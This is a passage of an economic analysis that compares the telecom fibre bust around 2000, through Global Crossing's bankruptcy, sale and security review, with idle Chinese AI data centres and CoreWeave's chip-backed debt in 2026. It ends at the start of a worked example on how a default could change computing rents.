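Global Crossing forecast traffic correctly but still went bankrupt. Odlyzko, whom lawyers consulted during lawsuits after the crash, gives this account in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an online discussion among network engineers. The company built the first transatlantic cable not owned by a group of established telephone companies, and planned to sell capacity to newcomers whom those companies would otherwise overcharge. It expected demand to double each year, but wrongly assumed that competitors would have trouble getting undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Several rivals who expected much faster growth built their own cables. Global Crossing's expansion into land networks made its position worse, and its accounting became questionable as competition grew.

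A cautious AI company could fail in the same way, because forecasting demand well wouldn't protect it from price cuts when its competitors build too much.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002, when its network reached 27 countries and more than 200 cities. Estimates of the network's cost differ. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026), a commentary on AI lending, cites the company's own figure of more than $15 billion. *Global Crossing Moves Along* (Light Reading, 2003), a trade press report, gives an estimate of nearly $4 billion from the company's filings with the US securities regulator. The larger figure may include businesses or land networks that the smaller one leaves out.

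In August 2002 Hutchison Telecommunications, part of the Hong Kong conglomerate Hutchison Whampoa, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia) agreed to pay $125 million each for a combined 61.5 per cent of a new company that would take over the network. The government of Singapore indirectly owned ST Telemedia. After Hutchison withdrew, ST Telemedia took over its share and paid the whole $250 million. Under the final terms, set out in the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2003), creditors got the remaining 38.5 per cent of the shares, $300 million in cash and $200 million in notes secured on the new company's property.

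At ST Telemedia's price, all the shares were worth about $407 million. Including the $200 million of new debt, the sale valued the company at about $607 million, which was 15 per cent of the lower estimate of the network's cost and 4 per cent of the higher one.

The creditors' shares were worth about $157 million at the same price, so they received roughly $657 million in total. Feeley puts the old debt and preferred stock at about $11 billion, which implies an average recovery of about 6 cents on the dollar. Lenders rank ahead of preferred shareholders, so they probably recovered somewhat more.

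ST Telemedia chose eight of the ten directors, and the creditors' committee chose two. In September 2011 the FCC approved the network's transfer to Level 3, an American competitor whose head had predicted a shortage of fibre in 2000. Ownership had spread to a new country for eight years before returning to the United States. If AI equipment followed the same course, the period of dispersed ownership could still matter, since eight years is longer than the useful life of most AI chips.

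### The security review

Global Crossing's cables carried traffic for the US military and other government agencies, so the sale needed more than a bankruptcy judge's approval. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. The FCC also had to approve the transfer of the company's licences, including those for landing undersea cables in the United States.

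The American bankruptcy court approved the plan on 26 December 2002. British and European regulators also approved the deal, according to the American law firm WilmerHale (2003), but the Department of Defense and the FBI resisted it. They feared that Hutchison might have ties to the Chinese government that could compromise a 99,000-mile network. Global Crossing hired Richard Perle, chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, to help overcome the opposition, according to Converge Digest, which cited a *New York Times* story. Hutchison withdrew on 30 April 2003.

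The FCC had meanwhile delayed its decision on the licences because security agencies asked it to wait until they had resolved their concerns. The delay gave the agencies time to bargain. They signed an agreement with Global Crossing and ST Telemedia, and on 8 October 2003 the FCC approved the transfer subject to conditions. ST Telemedia took control in December 2003, 16 months after the original deal.

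The agreement appears with the FCC's *Organizational Charts* for the new company. The other parties were the FBI and the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. It creates the posts of security director and security officer, and a board committee to oversee security. Its definitions cover wiretaps, customer records and the systems that manage the network. The companies also stated that ST Telemedia's commercial operations were separate from Singapore's government, and that no government would have special voting rights in Global Crossing.

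According to Internet News' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal*, ST Telemedia guaranteed American law enforcement access to the network for investigations, and board members had to be US citizens with security clearances. The citizenship rule may have applied only to the security directors, since the agreement treats those directors as a separate group.

The review left only ST Telemedia as a buyer, which paid the full $250 million that the two companies had offered together, and the creditors' share of the new company stayed at 38.5 per cent. The agencies objected to possible links with China and evidently not to state ownership, since the government of Singapore owned ST Telemedia. But they also had an easy alternative, because ST Telemedia was already a partner in the deal and was willing to double its payment. If both buyers had withdrawn, the government would have had to choose between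 a purchaser it distrusted and the possible break-up of a network that its own agencies used.

Delay was costly for a company in this position. Global Crossing told the FCC that without the sale it might have to cut services and lay off more staff. A security review of an AI company's assets could put the same pressure on the company while its chips lost value.

### The other buyers

Several other networks went to companies outside the United States and Europe. Between 2003 and 2005 a group led by China Netcom, a state-controlled Chinese telephone company, bought Asia Global Crossing, a Global Crossing affiliate that had run cables around East Asia. India's Reliance bought FLAG Telecom, whose cables linked Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and another Indian company, VSNL, bought the undersea network of the American conglomerate Tyco. All three paid far less than the networks had cost to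 build. Pivotal, an American private equity firm, bought Pacific Crossing, a cable between the United States and Japan in which Global Crossing had held a controlling interest.

The Chinese purchase shows the limits of the American review. Security agencies had opposed a Hong Kong company's bid for a stake in Global Crossing, yet a company under Chinese state control was able to buy the related network in Asia. The US government's leverage came mostly from American licences and property, and it would face the same difficulty with AI data centres in other countries.

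Most of these buyers were already in the telecom business and could run the cables, but they had not owned cables on this scale before, and a few years earlier most of them could not have afforded to build such networks. Feeley expects hyperscalers, companies with strong credit and government-backed investors to be the main buyers of AI sites after a bust, and he cites ST Telemedia as a precedent. The cable sales support his prediction about government-backed investors more than his prediction about established leaders such as the hyperscalers, since AT&T and the other large American carriers of the time bought none of the networks described here.

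### Who used the cheap capacity

Home internet users also benefited, but they would hardly have noticed the saving. Odlyzko calculated that, at prices around 2003, long-distance capacity for each home broadband customer cost about $2 a month, out of a typical monthly bill of $50. Most of the expense was in the local connection. American broadband lines grew from 2.8 million at the end of 1999 to nearly 20 million at the end of 2002, which widened the market for web companies, but the glut in long-distance fibre can explain only a little of that growth.

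People were also slow to find new uses for cheap capacity. Odlyzko studied the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss university network. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of this badly congested link in late 1998, traffic growth rose briefly and then returned to its usual rate. Two further capacity increases in 2000 made no large difference. Over nearly five years capacity grew by 165 per cent a year and traffic by 88 per cent, so users mostly gained speed and the link was less full than before.

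A common account also credits the glut with the rise of Indian call centres and software firms, which could now serve American customers cheaply. The prices make this plausible. A circuit like the one between New York and Los Angeles carries about 2,000 telephone calls at once, so each line cost about $900 a year in 2000 and less than $75 in 2002. For a call centre, a large expense had become trivial. However, TeleGeography's prices are for American and European routes, so they don't show how far costs fell on routes to India.

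Spammers and automated callers could have used the same cheap lines, but long-distance capacity was probably too small a part of their costs for the glut to matter much. A single 28,000-bit-per-second modem running at full speed could already send some 60,000 short emails a day. In 2000, before most of the price fall had reached customers, an automated caller who filled the New York circuit with 30-second calls would have paid less than a tenth of a cent per call for transmission. A fall to less than a hundredth of a cent would have changed little, since the caller also had to pay local telephone companies to deliver the calls.

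The same reasoning is less reassuring for AI. Someone who runs a large model for spam or fraud needs computing power for every message, and it may well be their largest expense. A 90 per cent fall in its price would help them more than cheap fibre helped anyone sending email.

### How long the glut lasted

Forecasters in 2002 expected the surplus to clear quickly. TeleGeography thought excess capacity was unlikely to push prices much lower, because they were already at or below cost. Gabriel raised the possibility of a shortage, since carriers had almost stopped lighting new fibre while demand kept growing. Odlyzko, writing about a year and a half later, still saw "gross overcapacity in some sectors" and expected considerable turmoil for the rest of the decade.

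A rough calculation supports the longer estimate. If 2 to 5 per cent of the fibre was lit in 2002, use had to grow 20- to 50-fold to light the rest, even if the equipment never improved. Internet traffic was doubling every year, and at that rate the growth would take four to six years. Total demand on American long-distance networks had been growing more slowly, about fourfold in four years, and at that rate it would take nine to eleven years. Better equipment would lengthen both estimates because each fibre would carry more. *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025), a comparison of the telecom and AI booms from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, concludes that demand eventually caught up and the investment was not wasted.

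Odlyzko tentatively suggests that companies never lit much of the fibre they laid around 2000, because better fibre came on the market before they needed it. Another engineer in the same discussion thought most of the old fibre should still work. The ducts did last. Carriers often buried four and filled only one, and in at least some cases they later pulled newer fibre through the empty ones. The closest equivalent to an empty duct in an AI data centre is the power connection.

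## China's idle AI data centres

China offers a more direct precedent for a glut of AI chips than railways or optical fibre do. By June 2026 it had more than 500 data centres built for AI, and most estimates put their use well below half of capacity. Yet its largest AI companies could not get enough advanced chips.

### How the centres came to be built

Chinese companies began racing to buy AI chips and find buildings for them in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Sixth Tone's opinion piece *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* counts over 500 new projects announced at the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024. The state had already started a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which steers data centres towards western provinces where power is cheap. Planners thought it might cost 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) in total, and that much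 money attracted speculators.

A Reuters review of government procurement documents, published in Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites a far larger announced total of more than 430 billion yuan for 128 projects in the first quarter of 2025. That total includes plans as well as spending. Reuters counted 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

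Local governments offered construction grants and vouchers for computing time, which drew in companies that knew little about the business. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local officials expected the government and state firms to be the customers, so they built without checking what the market needed. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) compares the result to property development, in which the owner builds the rooms and waits for tenants.

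Officials also had career reasons to build. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), another Huxiu commentary, explains that Beijing wanted the country to be self-sufficient in computing power, and local officials needed measurable, visible results to show their superiors, who judged them on investment and installed capacity. The companies running the centres, however, depended on selling GPU-hours. One county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

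### How empty they are

The most quoted estimates of utilisation range from 20 to 37 per cent. Four people told Reuters in 2025 that it was 20 to 30 per cent. The server maker Inspur's research institute estimates about 30 per cent, and an executive at Tencent Cloud says less than 30. The highest figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, which found that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion GPU-hours available in 2025, or 36.8 per cent.

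CAICT's figure looks the most reliable, but it can hardly cover every AI chip in the country. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion GPU-hours, whereas the most advanced production line at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is expected to make 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, according to 赛格大道. The count may well leave out the clusters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent run for themselves, which are the busiest.

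People also mean different things by "utilisation". 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an analysis from the news site Guancha, separates five meanings:

- the share of racks with equipment in them
- the share of installed machines that are switched on
- how hard the chips work while running
- how much of a training run is useful work, after time lost to communication and breakdowns
- the share of capacity that brings in paid orders

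A data centre can score well on one measure of utilisation and badly on another. Tencent Cloud's estimate multiplies two such measures. Chips run at about 60 per cent of their rated speed and are loaded about half the time, so they deliver roughly 30 per cent of their rated performance. By this estimate, only about half of the capacity is unused for lack of work. Better engineering could recover some of the speed lost while chips are working, without new customers.

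Guancha applies the same caution to a JPMorgan report that up to 80 per cent of Chinese data centres might be idle, because that figure combines AI centres with ordinary web hosting. 郭 contrasts China's 36.8 per cent utilisation with a 1 per cent vacancy rate in North America, but vacancy counts only unleased space, and tenants can also leave their chips idle.

The Guancha and Huxiu pieces both describe a centre in a western city with room for about a thousand chips. Fewer than half of its racks are full, its servers are busy less than 30 per cent of the time, and it costs over 30 million yuan a year to run. On average, then, at most 150 chips are in use, and each GPU-hour used costs at least 23 yuan (about $3.40). If the centre were full and always busy, a GPU-hour would cost about 7 yuan even if the running costs doubled.

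### Why low rents did not fill them

Many Chinese data centres stayed empty, while Britain's overbuilt railways kept running. The same economics should have led the centres' owners to cut rents until somebody took the capacity, so the vacancies suggest that price was only part of the problem.

Some centres are idle partly because of their chips. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run at close to full load, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. Software written for Nvidia chips needs a lot of adaptation to run on another make, and the work may fail. A customer who would spend more on adapting its model than it saves on rent won't move, even if the rent is zero. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) likewise attributes the idle low- and mid-tier capacity to incompatible software, poor matching of buyers with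 sellers and weak scheduling.

Location also matters, though less than people often suppose. 郭 gives the east 56 per cent of AI capacity and an estimated 74 per cent of demand, and the west 33 per cent of capacity and 11 per cent of demand. If each region served only its own customers, a national utilisation rate of 36.8 per cent would mean about 49 per cent in the east and 12 per cent in the west, so about half of even the eastern capacity would be idle. The delay to Shanghai from some regions is as much as 100 milliseconds, which is too long for jobs such as coordinating self-driving cars but would hardly matter to someone using a chatbot.

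Demand also shifted from training large models to adapting existing ones. Many investors had built data centres for companies that wanted to train large models. Then in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched a leading OpenAI model at a fraction of the computing cost, and many rivals gave up training their own. Sixth Tone reported that only about a tenth of the 144 companies that had registered language models with the Chinese regulator in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. The rest mostly adapted existing models, typically DeepSeek's. That work needs less computing power, and customers prefer to have it done in data centres close to the big cities.

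Smaller centres could do much of this newer work. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), training a leading model from scratch takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end chips, but a small or medium-sized centre can fine-tune smaller models or run models for users. Operators often lacked the skill to do this. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), describes a project whose staff did not understand the underlying software libraries for its chips. Use stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came to work on site, then rose above 80 per cent.

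### Rents, owners and chips

There is less evidence on rents than on idleness. 郭 describes a price war among centres with fewer than 500 chips but gives no prices, and SemiAnalysis says data-centre developers compete heavily on price. In November 2026 the market-data firm SMM released an index of rents for different GPU models, which may eventually show how far rents at the good and bad ends of the market have diverged.

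Finances varied with size, as 郭's breakdown shows.

| Size of centre | Use | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of racks filled, but servers 25–40% used | Six to eight years to repay the investment, with a high risk of early losses |
| About 1,000 chips | 60–85% at the best, 25–45% at most state-owned and western centres | Good profits at the best, long-running losses at the others |
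| Under 500 chips | Not given | Most lose money |

The big clusters use their servers no more intensively than the weaker mid-sized ones, but they do have long contracts.

Listed companies had mixed results. The data-centre operator 光环新网 (Sinnet) lost 759 million yuan in 2025, when it opened a record 26,000 new racks and only about 60 per cent of its racks were occupied. 农尚环境 ran out of money at a computing centre in Guangzhou early in 2026 and stopped all work there after shareholders failed to pay in promised capital. But 并行科技 (Paratera), which sells computing services, increased its profit from computing more than eightfold in 2025.

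Local governments' investment companies, which were already deep in debt, bear much of the loss. They can probably keep an idle centre for longer than a private lender would, since the officials behind them have little to gain from admitting the loss. This may be why China has seen abandoned projects and price cuts but no large sell-off of chips like the telecom cable sales after 2001. Sixth Tone reports that some owners did look for buyers.

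Huxiu's commentary warns that AI equipment may now lose its value within two years, making a data centre obsolete before it has repaid its cost. 郭 reports that some high-end chips were still worth 70 per cent of their original price after five years of depreciation. Both can be true in a market where US export controls make the best chips hard to replace. Neither is much help in estimating the price of idle chips from minor brands, which may have no buyers.

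### Limits on building and a network for the surplus

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, began a nationwide assessment of data centres early in 2025. Reuters found that the agency had tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter said that new projects would also need a signed customer and a minimum rate of use, but did not give the thresholds. Huxiu reports that the agency had also restricted new large centres by mid-2026.

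Construction continued anyway, with nearly 400 more AI centres planned or under way in June 2026. In July, the western city of Qingyang started building one costing 5.1 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties competing for data centres that month and sometimes beating major cities. The rules affected who could approve a project more than what officials gained from it.

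In May 2025 the industry ministry announced a plan to link existing computing centres across the country, whatever their owner or technology, with common standards and identification systems by 2026 (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). The ministry was also working with the three state telecom companies on a platform to sell surplus computing power, in effect a national cloud service. An official at CAICT said the target for standard connections between public centres nationwide was 2028.

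By October 2026 the network had connected 578 pools of computing power in all 31 provinces, and Huxiu estimates that it reaches about 70 per cent of AI capacity. Selling that capacity has proved harder than connecting it. Splitting a job between different makes of chip slows it down badly, and Economic Daily said in November that centres with different owners still had no trusted way to measure and settle payment for the computing they supplied to one another. Owners who can't be sure of payment have little reason to take on work from other centres.

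### Whether the surplus was absorbed

Demand for computing grew after DeepSeek. Chinese users' daily token consumption rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. A Tencent executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) said that computing rental grew 62 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. One leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because its capacity was nearly full.

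Little of this reached the idle centres. In October and November 2026, 郭 and Economic Daily still named small operators and local state platforms as the main holders of unused capacity. Both also quote the 36.8 per cent figure as if it were current, but it describes 2025, so it can't show whether demand over the past year took up any of the idle capacity. Most likely, good capacity filled up and poor capacity mostly did not.

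Large companies looked elsewhere. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis study (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), finds that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, and forecasts that Chinese cloud companies' leasing abroad will double between 2026 and 2029. SMIC's 2.6 million chips fall short of demand for at least 4.2 million Chinese-made ones. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power, close to Beijing, has attracted so many of the big companies that its capacity is often said to have grown tenfold in a year, to 12.5 gigawatts. That total includes sites that exist only on paper.

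Investors were meanwhile losing confidence in the whole sector. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell by 40 per cent in less than four months. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) puts the loss at about $480 billion and attributes the fall to high valuations, doubts about AI demand and curbs on Chinese exports. China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) notes that the fall wiped out only that year's gains and links it to a worldwide retreat from AI shares. The best chips were fully booked at the time, so the fall is weak evidence of whether the idle centres would ever fill. It could still make funding scarcer. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together more than doubled their capital spending in the second quarter of 2026, to $20 billion, and for the first time on record all three spent more cash than they brought in.

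### Who used the cheap capacity

Officials intended the centres for small local firms. A new centre in Zhengzhou reportedly gave free computing vouchers to local technology companies, and Sixth Tone expressed hope that start-ups in western China would benefit in the same way. It is unclear how many did. In November 2026, Economic Daily was still proposing hourly passes and simple packages for small firms and research teams, along with subsidies for users instead of builders, which suggests that few had signed up.

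Cheap idle chips also don't explain the strong open-weight models that Chinese labs released in 2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. 赛格大道 attributes the labs' progress partly to advanced chips they rented in data centres abroad, and says that Chinese chips were still catching up for the most demanding training. The one clear change in developers' behaviour, the retreat from training after the release of R1, a cheap and capable model, helped to cause the glut rather than resulting from it.

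There is no evidence on whether the glut affected safety, for example by making operators with idle chips less careful about their customers. Reuters, 赛格大道 and 郭 cover debt, chips, rates of use and industrial policy, but none of them mentions safety testing, customer checks or misuse of cheap computing power.

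## CoreWeave and loans secured on AI chips

A Chinese local government can leave idle chips on its books for years. CoreWeave has less time, because it bought most of its equipment with borrowed money that it must repay on fixed dates. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, more than three times its debt a year earlier, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). No company has yet failed after borrowing on this scale against AI chips. The nearest precedent is cryptocurrency mining, CoreWeave's original business.

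### Mining machines and mining sites

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. It stockpiled Nvidia GPUs early and later switched them to cloud computing (金融界, *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*, 2026). Miners run computers that compete to solve arithmetic puzzles for new coins. At the time, people mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly with GPUs, while Bitcoin miners used specialised machines that could do nothing else.

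Mining has crashed twice since then. Ethereum lost more than 90 per cent of its value during 2018, miners stopped buying GPUs, and many sold theirs, largely to gamers. Nvidia was stuck with months of unsold cards, and its chief executive blamed a "crypto hangover." Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and second-hand prices of high-end gaming cards fell by about half that year. The price of Bitcoin machines per unit of speed fell further, by roughly four-fifths between late 2021 and late 2022. Owners of older models shipped them to wherever electricity was cheapest or switched them off.

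Some miners had borrowed against their machines. Stronghold Digital Mining, in Pennsylvania, handed about 26,000 of them to a lender in August 2022 to cancel $67 million of debt, or about $2,600 a machine. Iris Energy, an Australian company, had borrowed through separate subsidiaries that held its machines. When the machines no longer earned enough to cover the payments, it let the subsidiaries default and kept its sites. It has since become a neocloud.

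Core Scientific, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept mining while its creditors negotiated. It left court protection in January 2024 and five months later agreed to host CoreWeave's GPUs at former mining sites for 12 years. CoreWeave tried to buy the company in 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down. The two companies now run a data centre together in Dalton, Georgia.

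In these cases the machines lost most of their value within a year, while new, richer tenants took over the sites. That was partly luck, since demand for AI took off just as miners were failing. AI chips would also be harder to sell to the public than gaming cards were. The H100, the Nvidia chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023, has no video output and usually comes in a server with seven others.

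### What an H100 earns

The H100 went on sale in 2022 and has the longest record of rents among recent AI chips. Feeley reports that SemiAnalysis's index of short-term H100 rents fell by about 57 per cent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. A chip that rented for $4 an hour at the start would have rented for about $1.70 at the end. AI use grew quickly throughout, but this didn't protect the owners of existing chips from falling rents.

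Rents started rising in 2026, and by the spring SemiAnalysis was writing about a GPU shortage. Indexes differ on the level, though. In mid-October one stood at $2.74 a GPU-hour and another at $3.53, 29 per cent more (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The lower figure comes from rentals that neoclouds completed, with more weight given to large rentals and extreme prices adjusted. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, for customers who want a chip immediately and without a long commitment. It counts small sellers as much as large ones and can include prices that nobody has paid.

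The completed-rental index had risen 4.6 per cent in 30 days, which implies that it started at about $2.62. Feeley wrote later that month that he saw no sustained recovery in H100 rents. One month's rise doesn't refute him, but CoreWeave's prices also suggest scarcity. The company charges more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts and $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years, according to *CoreWeave*, a commentary on its filings by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Customers normally pay more for a short commitment, but paying roughly twice as much suggests that they badly want chips now and that long-term customers expect chips to be cheaper later.

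### Six years on paper

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. CoreWeave uses six years for its servers. Nebius, another neocloud, lengthened its estimate from four years to five in January 2026. If 20,000 chips and their servers cost $800 million, the owner records a cost of $133 million a year over six years, or $200 million a year over four. The longer period makes profits look better without bringing in any cash.

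Feeley objects that owners were lengthening these periods while rents were falling. After two years, the 20,000 chips would still be worth $533 million in the six-year accounts. If their resale price had fallen 57 per cent, as rents did, they would sell for $344 million.

The objection is confused because a six-year life is an estimate of how long a chip will do useful work, and a chip can keep working profitably long after its resale price has collapsed. In autumn 2026, H100s were entering roughly their fourth year and still rented for far more than they cost to run. This supports a long working life, but it happened during a shortage. In a glut, the same chips might earn little more than the cost of their power.

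Wear is a smaller problem. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) puts the failure rate of modern data-centre GPUs at about 9 per cent a year. The figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, during which Meta recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures in 54 days. At that rate, about 57 per cent of a cluster would survive six years if every failure destroyed a chip. But Meta counted interruptions to training, some of which technicians can fix, so the real losses are probably lower.

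For lenders, a chip's resale price matters more than its accounting life, but there is very little information about resale prices. McNulty compares chips with aircraft, which have certified appraisers, a global registry, standard maintenance records and a second-hand market that goes back to the 1970s. For chips, there is an index of H100 rents, which started in 2024, and a start-up that raised $5.7 million in October 2025 to build an exchange for contracts on computing power. Both concern rents, so a lender still has to guess what 20,000 used H100s would sell for.

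### How the loans work

CoreWeave puts many of its large purchases in separate subsidiaries, as Iris Energy did. A subsidiary buys the chips for a particular customer or group of customers and borrows against the chips and the customers' contracts. Lenders release the money in stages as the hardware arrives, an arrangement called a delayed-draw term loan. The customers' payments go first to the lenders, who get their principal back over the life of the loan.

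The amount lent and the interest rate both depend on the customer. One of the loans advances 90 per cent against contracts with one class of customer, reportedly Microsoft, and 75 per cent against contracts with the next, reportedly OpenAI. The loans of 2026 show how the interest rate varies. The margin is what the borrower pays above a benchmark interest rate.

| Signed | Amount | Customers | Margin (percentage points) | Credit rating |
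|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Reportedly Meta | 2.25 on the floating-rate half | Investment grade |
| May | $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | 4.50 | Below investment grade |
| August | $2.6 billion | A mix of AI, finance and technology companies | 5.50 | Below investment grade |
| December | $4.35 billion | Meta | 3.00 | Investment grade |

All three main rating agencies rate CoreWeave itself below investment grade, or junk. The Meta loans can be rated higher because lenders expect Meta's payments to cover them. The difference matters to life insurers, the main buyers of privately sold data-centre debt. Feeley explains that under American rules an insurer must set aside about nine times as much capital for a bond rated B as for one rated A-minus.

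CoreWeave's published documents contain no guarantee of the loans from Meta. Under its filed agreement, Meta pays for services it receives, so Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the lenders still depend on CoreWeave to deliver the capacity on time and keep it running. About 98 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue comes from take-or-pay contracts, but a customer only has to pay for capacity that is available. If events outside CoreWeave's control delay an order by 30 days, OpenAI can cancel it and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not yet earned, which CoreWeave may already have spent on construction.

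The contracts also end before many of CoreWeave's obligations do. Its long customer contracts run for four or five years, while its leases on data-centre buildings run for 12 to 15. A building leased in 2026 will therefore need a second and probably a third set of customers. Fortune (2025) reports that by November 2025 CoreWeave had promised $34 billion in payments on leases that would start between then and 2028.

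CoreWeave's August loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it run for about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). The contracts behind its earlier loans of this kind lasted until the debt was due. When the August contracts end, CoreWeave may renew them or rent the chips to someone else, subject to conditions that it has not published. In the loan's last two years, the lenders will rely on what the chips, by then about three years old, can earn.

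Global Data Center Hub regards the extra percentage point on the August loan, compared with the May loan, as the first market price for that risk. The extra point comes to $26 million a year on $2.6 billion. Some of it may have nothing to do with old chips, because the two loans have different customers and investors' view of neoclouds may have changed over the summer.

CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee said that loans on shorter contracts let the company serve a wider variety of customers. This makes CoreWeave less dependent on a few very large customers, but it also means that more of its chips will go to companies less well known than Meta, even before any bankruptcies.

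### The fall in CoreWeave's bonds

CoreWeave was growing fast when investors became worried. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, 168 per cent more than a year earlier, and customers had signed contracts for another $132.5 billion. But the company made only $207 million from operations and owed $846 million in interest for the quarter, so it lost $709 million overall. It also had to keep buying chips, and *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that it spent $7.5 billion more cash on building that quarter than its operations brought in.

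Besides its loans secured on chips, CoreWeave has sold unsecured bonds. The whole principal of each bond is due on a single date, in most cases in 2031 or 2032, and CoreWeave will probably have to borrow again to repay it.

Investors had been growing more confident until the summer. Applied Digital, which is building a data centre for CoreWeave in North Dakota, borrowed for the project at 10 per cent in November 2025 and at 7 per cent in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave itself sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 per cent (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*).

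On 14 October those yields passed 15 per cent, and CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 per cent in a day. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, could not find a clear cause. High inflation figures that morning had pushed up interest rates on US government debt, and several AI companies had delayed selling shares to the public. A week later the South Korean neocloud Elice lost 32 per cent of its value on its first day of trading, and CoreWeave's bonds fell again. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, quotes a portfolio manager as saying that such small foreign events "wouldn't have meant much" a few weeks earlier.

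One set of CoreWeave bonds, due in 2031, fell to 79.25 cents on the dollar. They pay $9.75 a year for every $100 of debt, so a buyer at that price would earn about 12.3 per cent a year in interest. If CoreWeave repaid in full in 2031, the buyer would also gain $20.75 per $100 of debt, for a total yield of just under 16 per cent a year.

The prices of loans secured on chips hardly moved. Around 22 October, the March loan traded at 98.5 to 99.5 cents on the dollar and the May loan at 99 to 99.5. The August loan, which matures after its customer contracts end, had fallen about three cents since the start of the month and traded at 97.75 to 98.75. Investors evidently thought that CoreWeave might fail but that its chips and contracts would still repay most lenders.

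The gap widened in November. On the 25th, the 2031 bonds yielded 17.9 per cent, while banks were discussing the new Meta loan at 7 to 7.5 per cent. The price of insurance against default implied a more than 70 per cent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, according to *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026). Sellers of that insurance also charge for taking on the risk, so the price overstates the odds they expect, perhaps by a lot. Goldman Sachs analysts had argued in October that the market was overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating what its chips would earn.

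CoreWeave's finance chief said in November that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027. It expects to raise money from secured loans, share sales and customers, who are due to pay about $9 billion in advance over three months. These customers are in effect lending to CoreWeave, and some are AI labs that themselves depend on investors.

Early in December, investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $4.35 billion Meta loan. CoreWeave's 2032 bonds recovered from 71.75 to 79.25 cents on the dollar within about a week, although insurance against its default still cost more than twice as much as in June. 金融界 puts CoreWeave's total debt at $42.7 billion, less than the balance-sheet figure, probably because the two figures leave out different items. Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion on new equipment and buildings in 2027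 and to use up more than $27 billion in cash.

Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off" money to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. The December loan shows that he overstated this. But the March loan to serve Meta cost 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark and the December loan cost 3, so borrowing against chips had become more expensive even with a very strong customer.

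### What a cheaper purchase does to the rent

A simplified example of a cluster illustrates how much a default could change the price of computing power. All the figures are assumed, round numbers.

A company buys 20,000 chips with their servers for $800 million. It puts in $200 million of its own money and borrows the other $600 million at 10 per cent a year, to be repaid in five equal yearly payments. It sells 80 per cent of the available chip-hours, and running the cluster costs $0.50 for each chip-hour sold.

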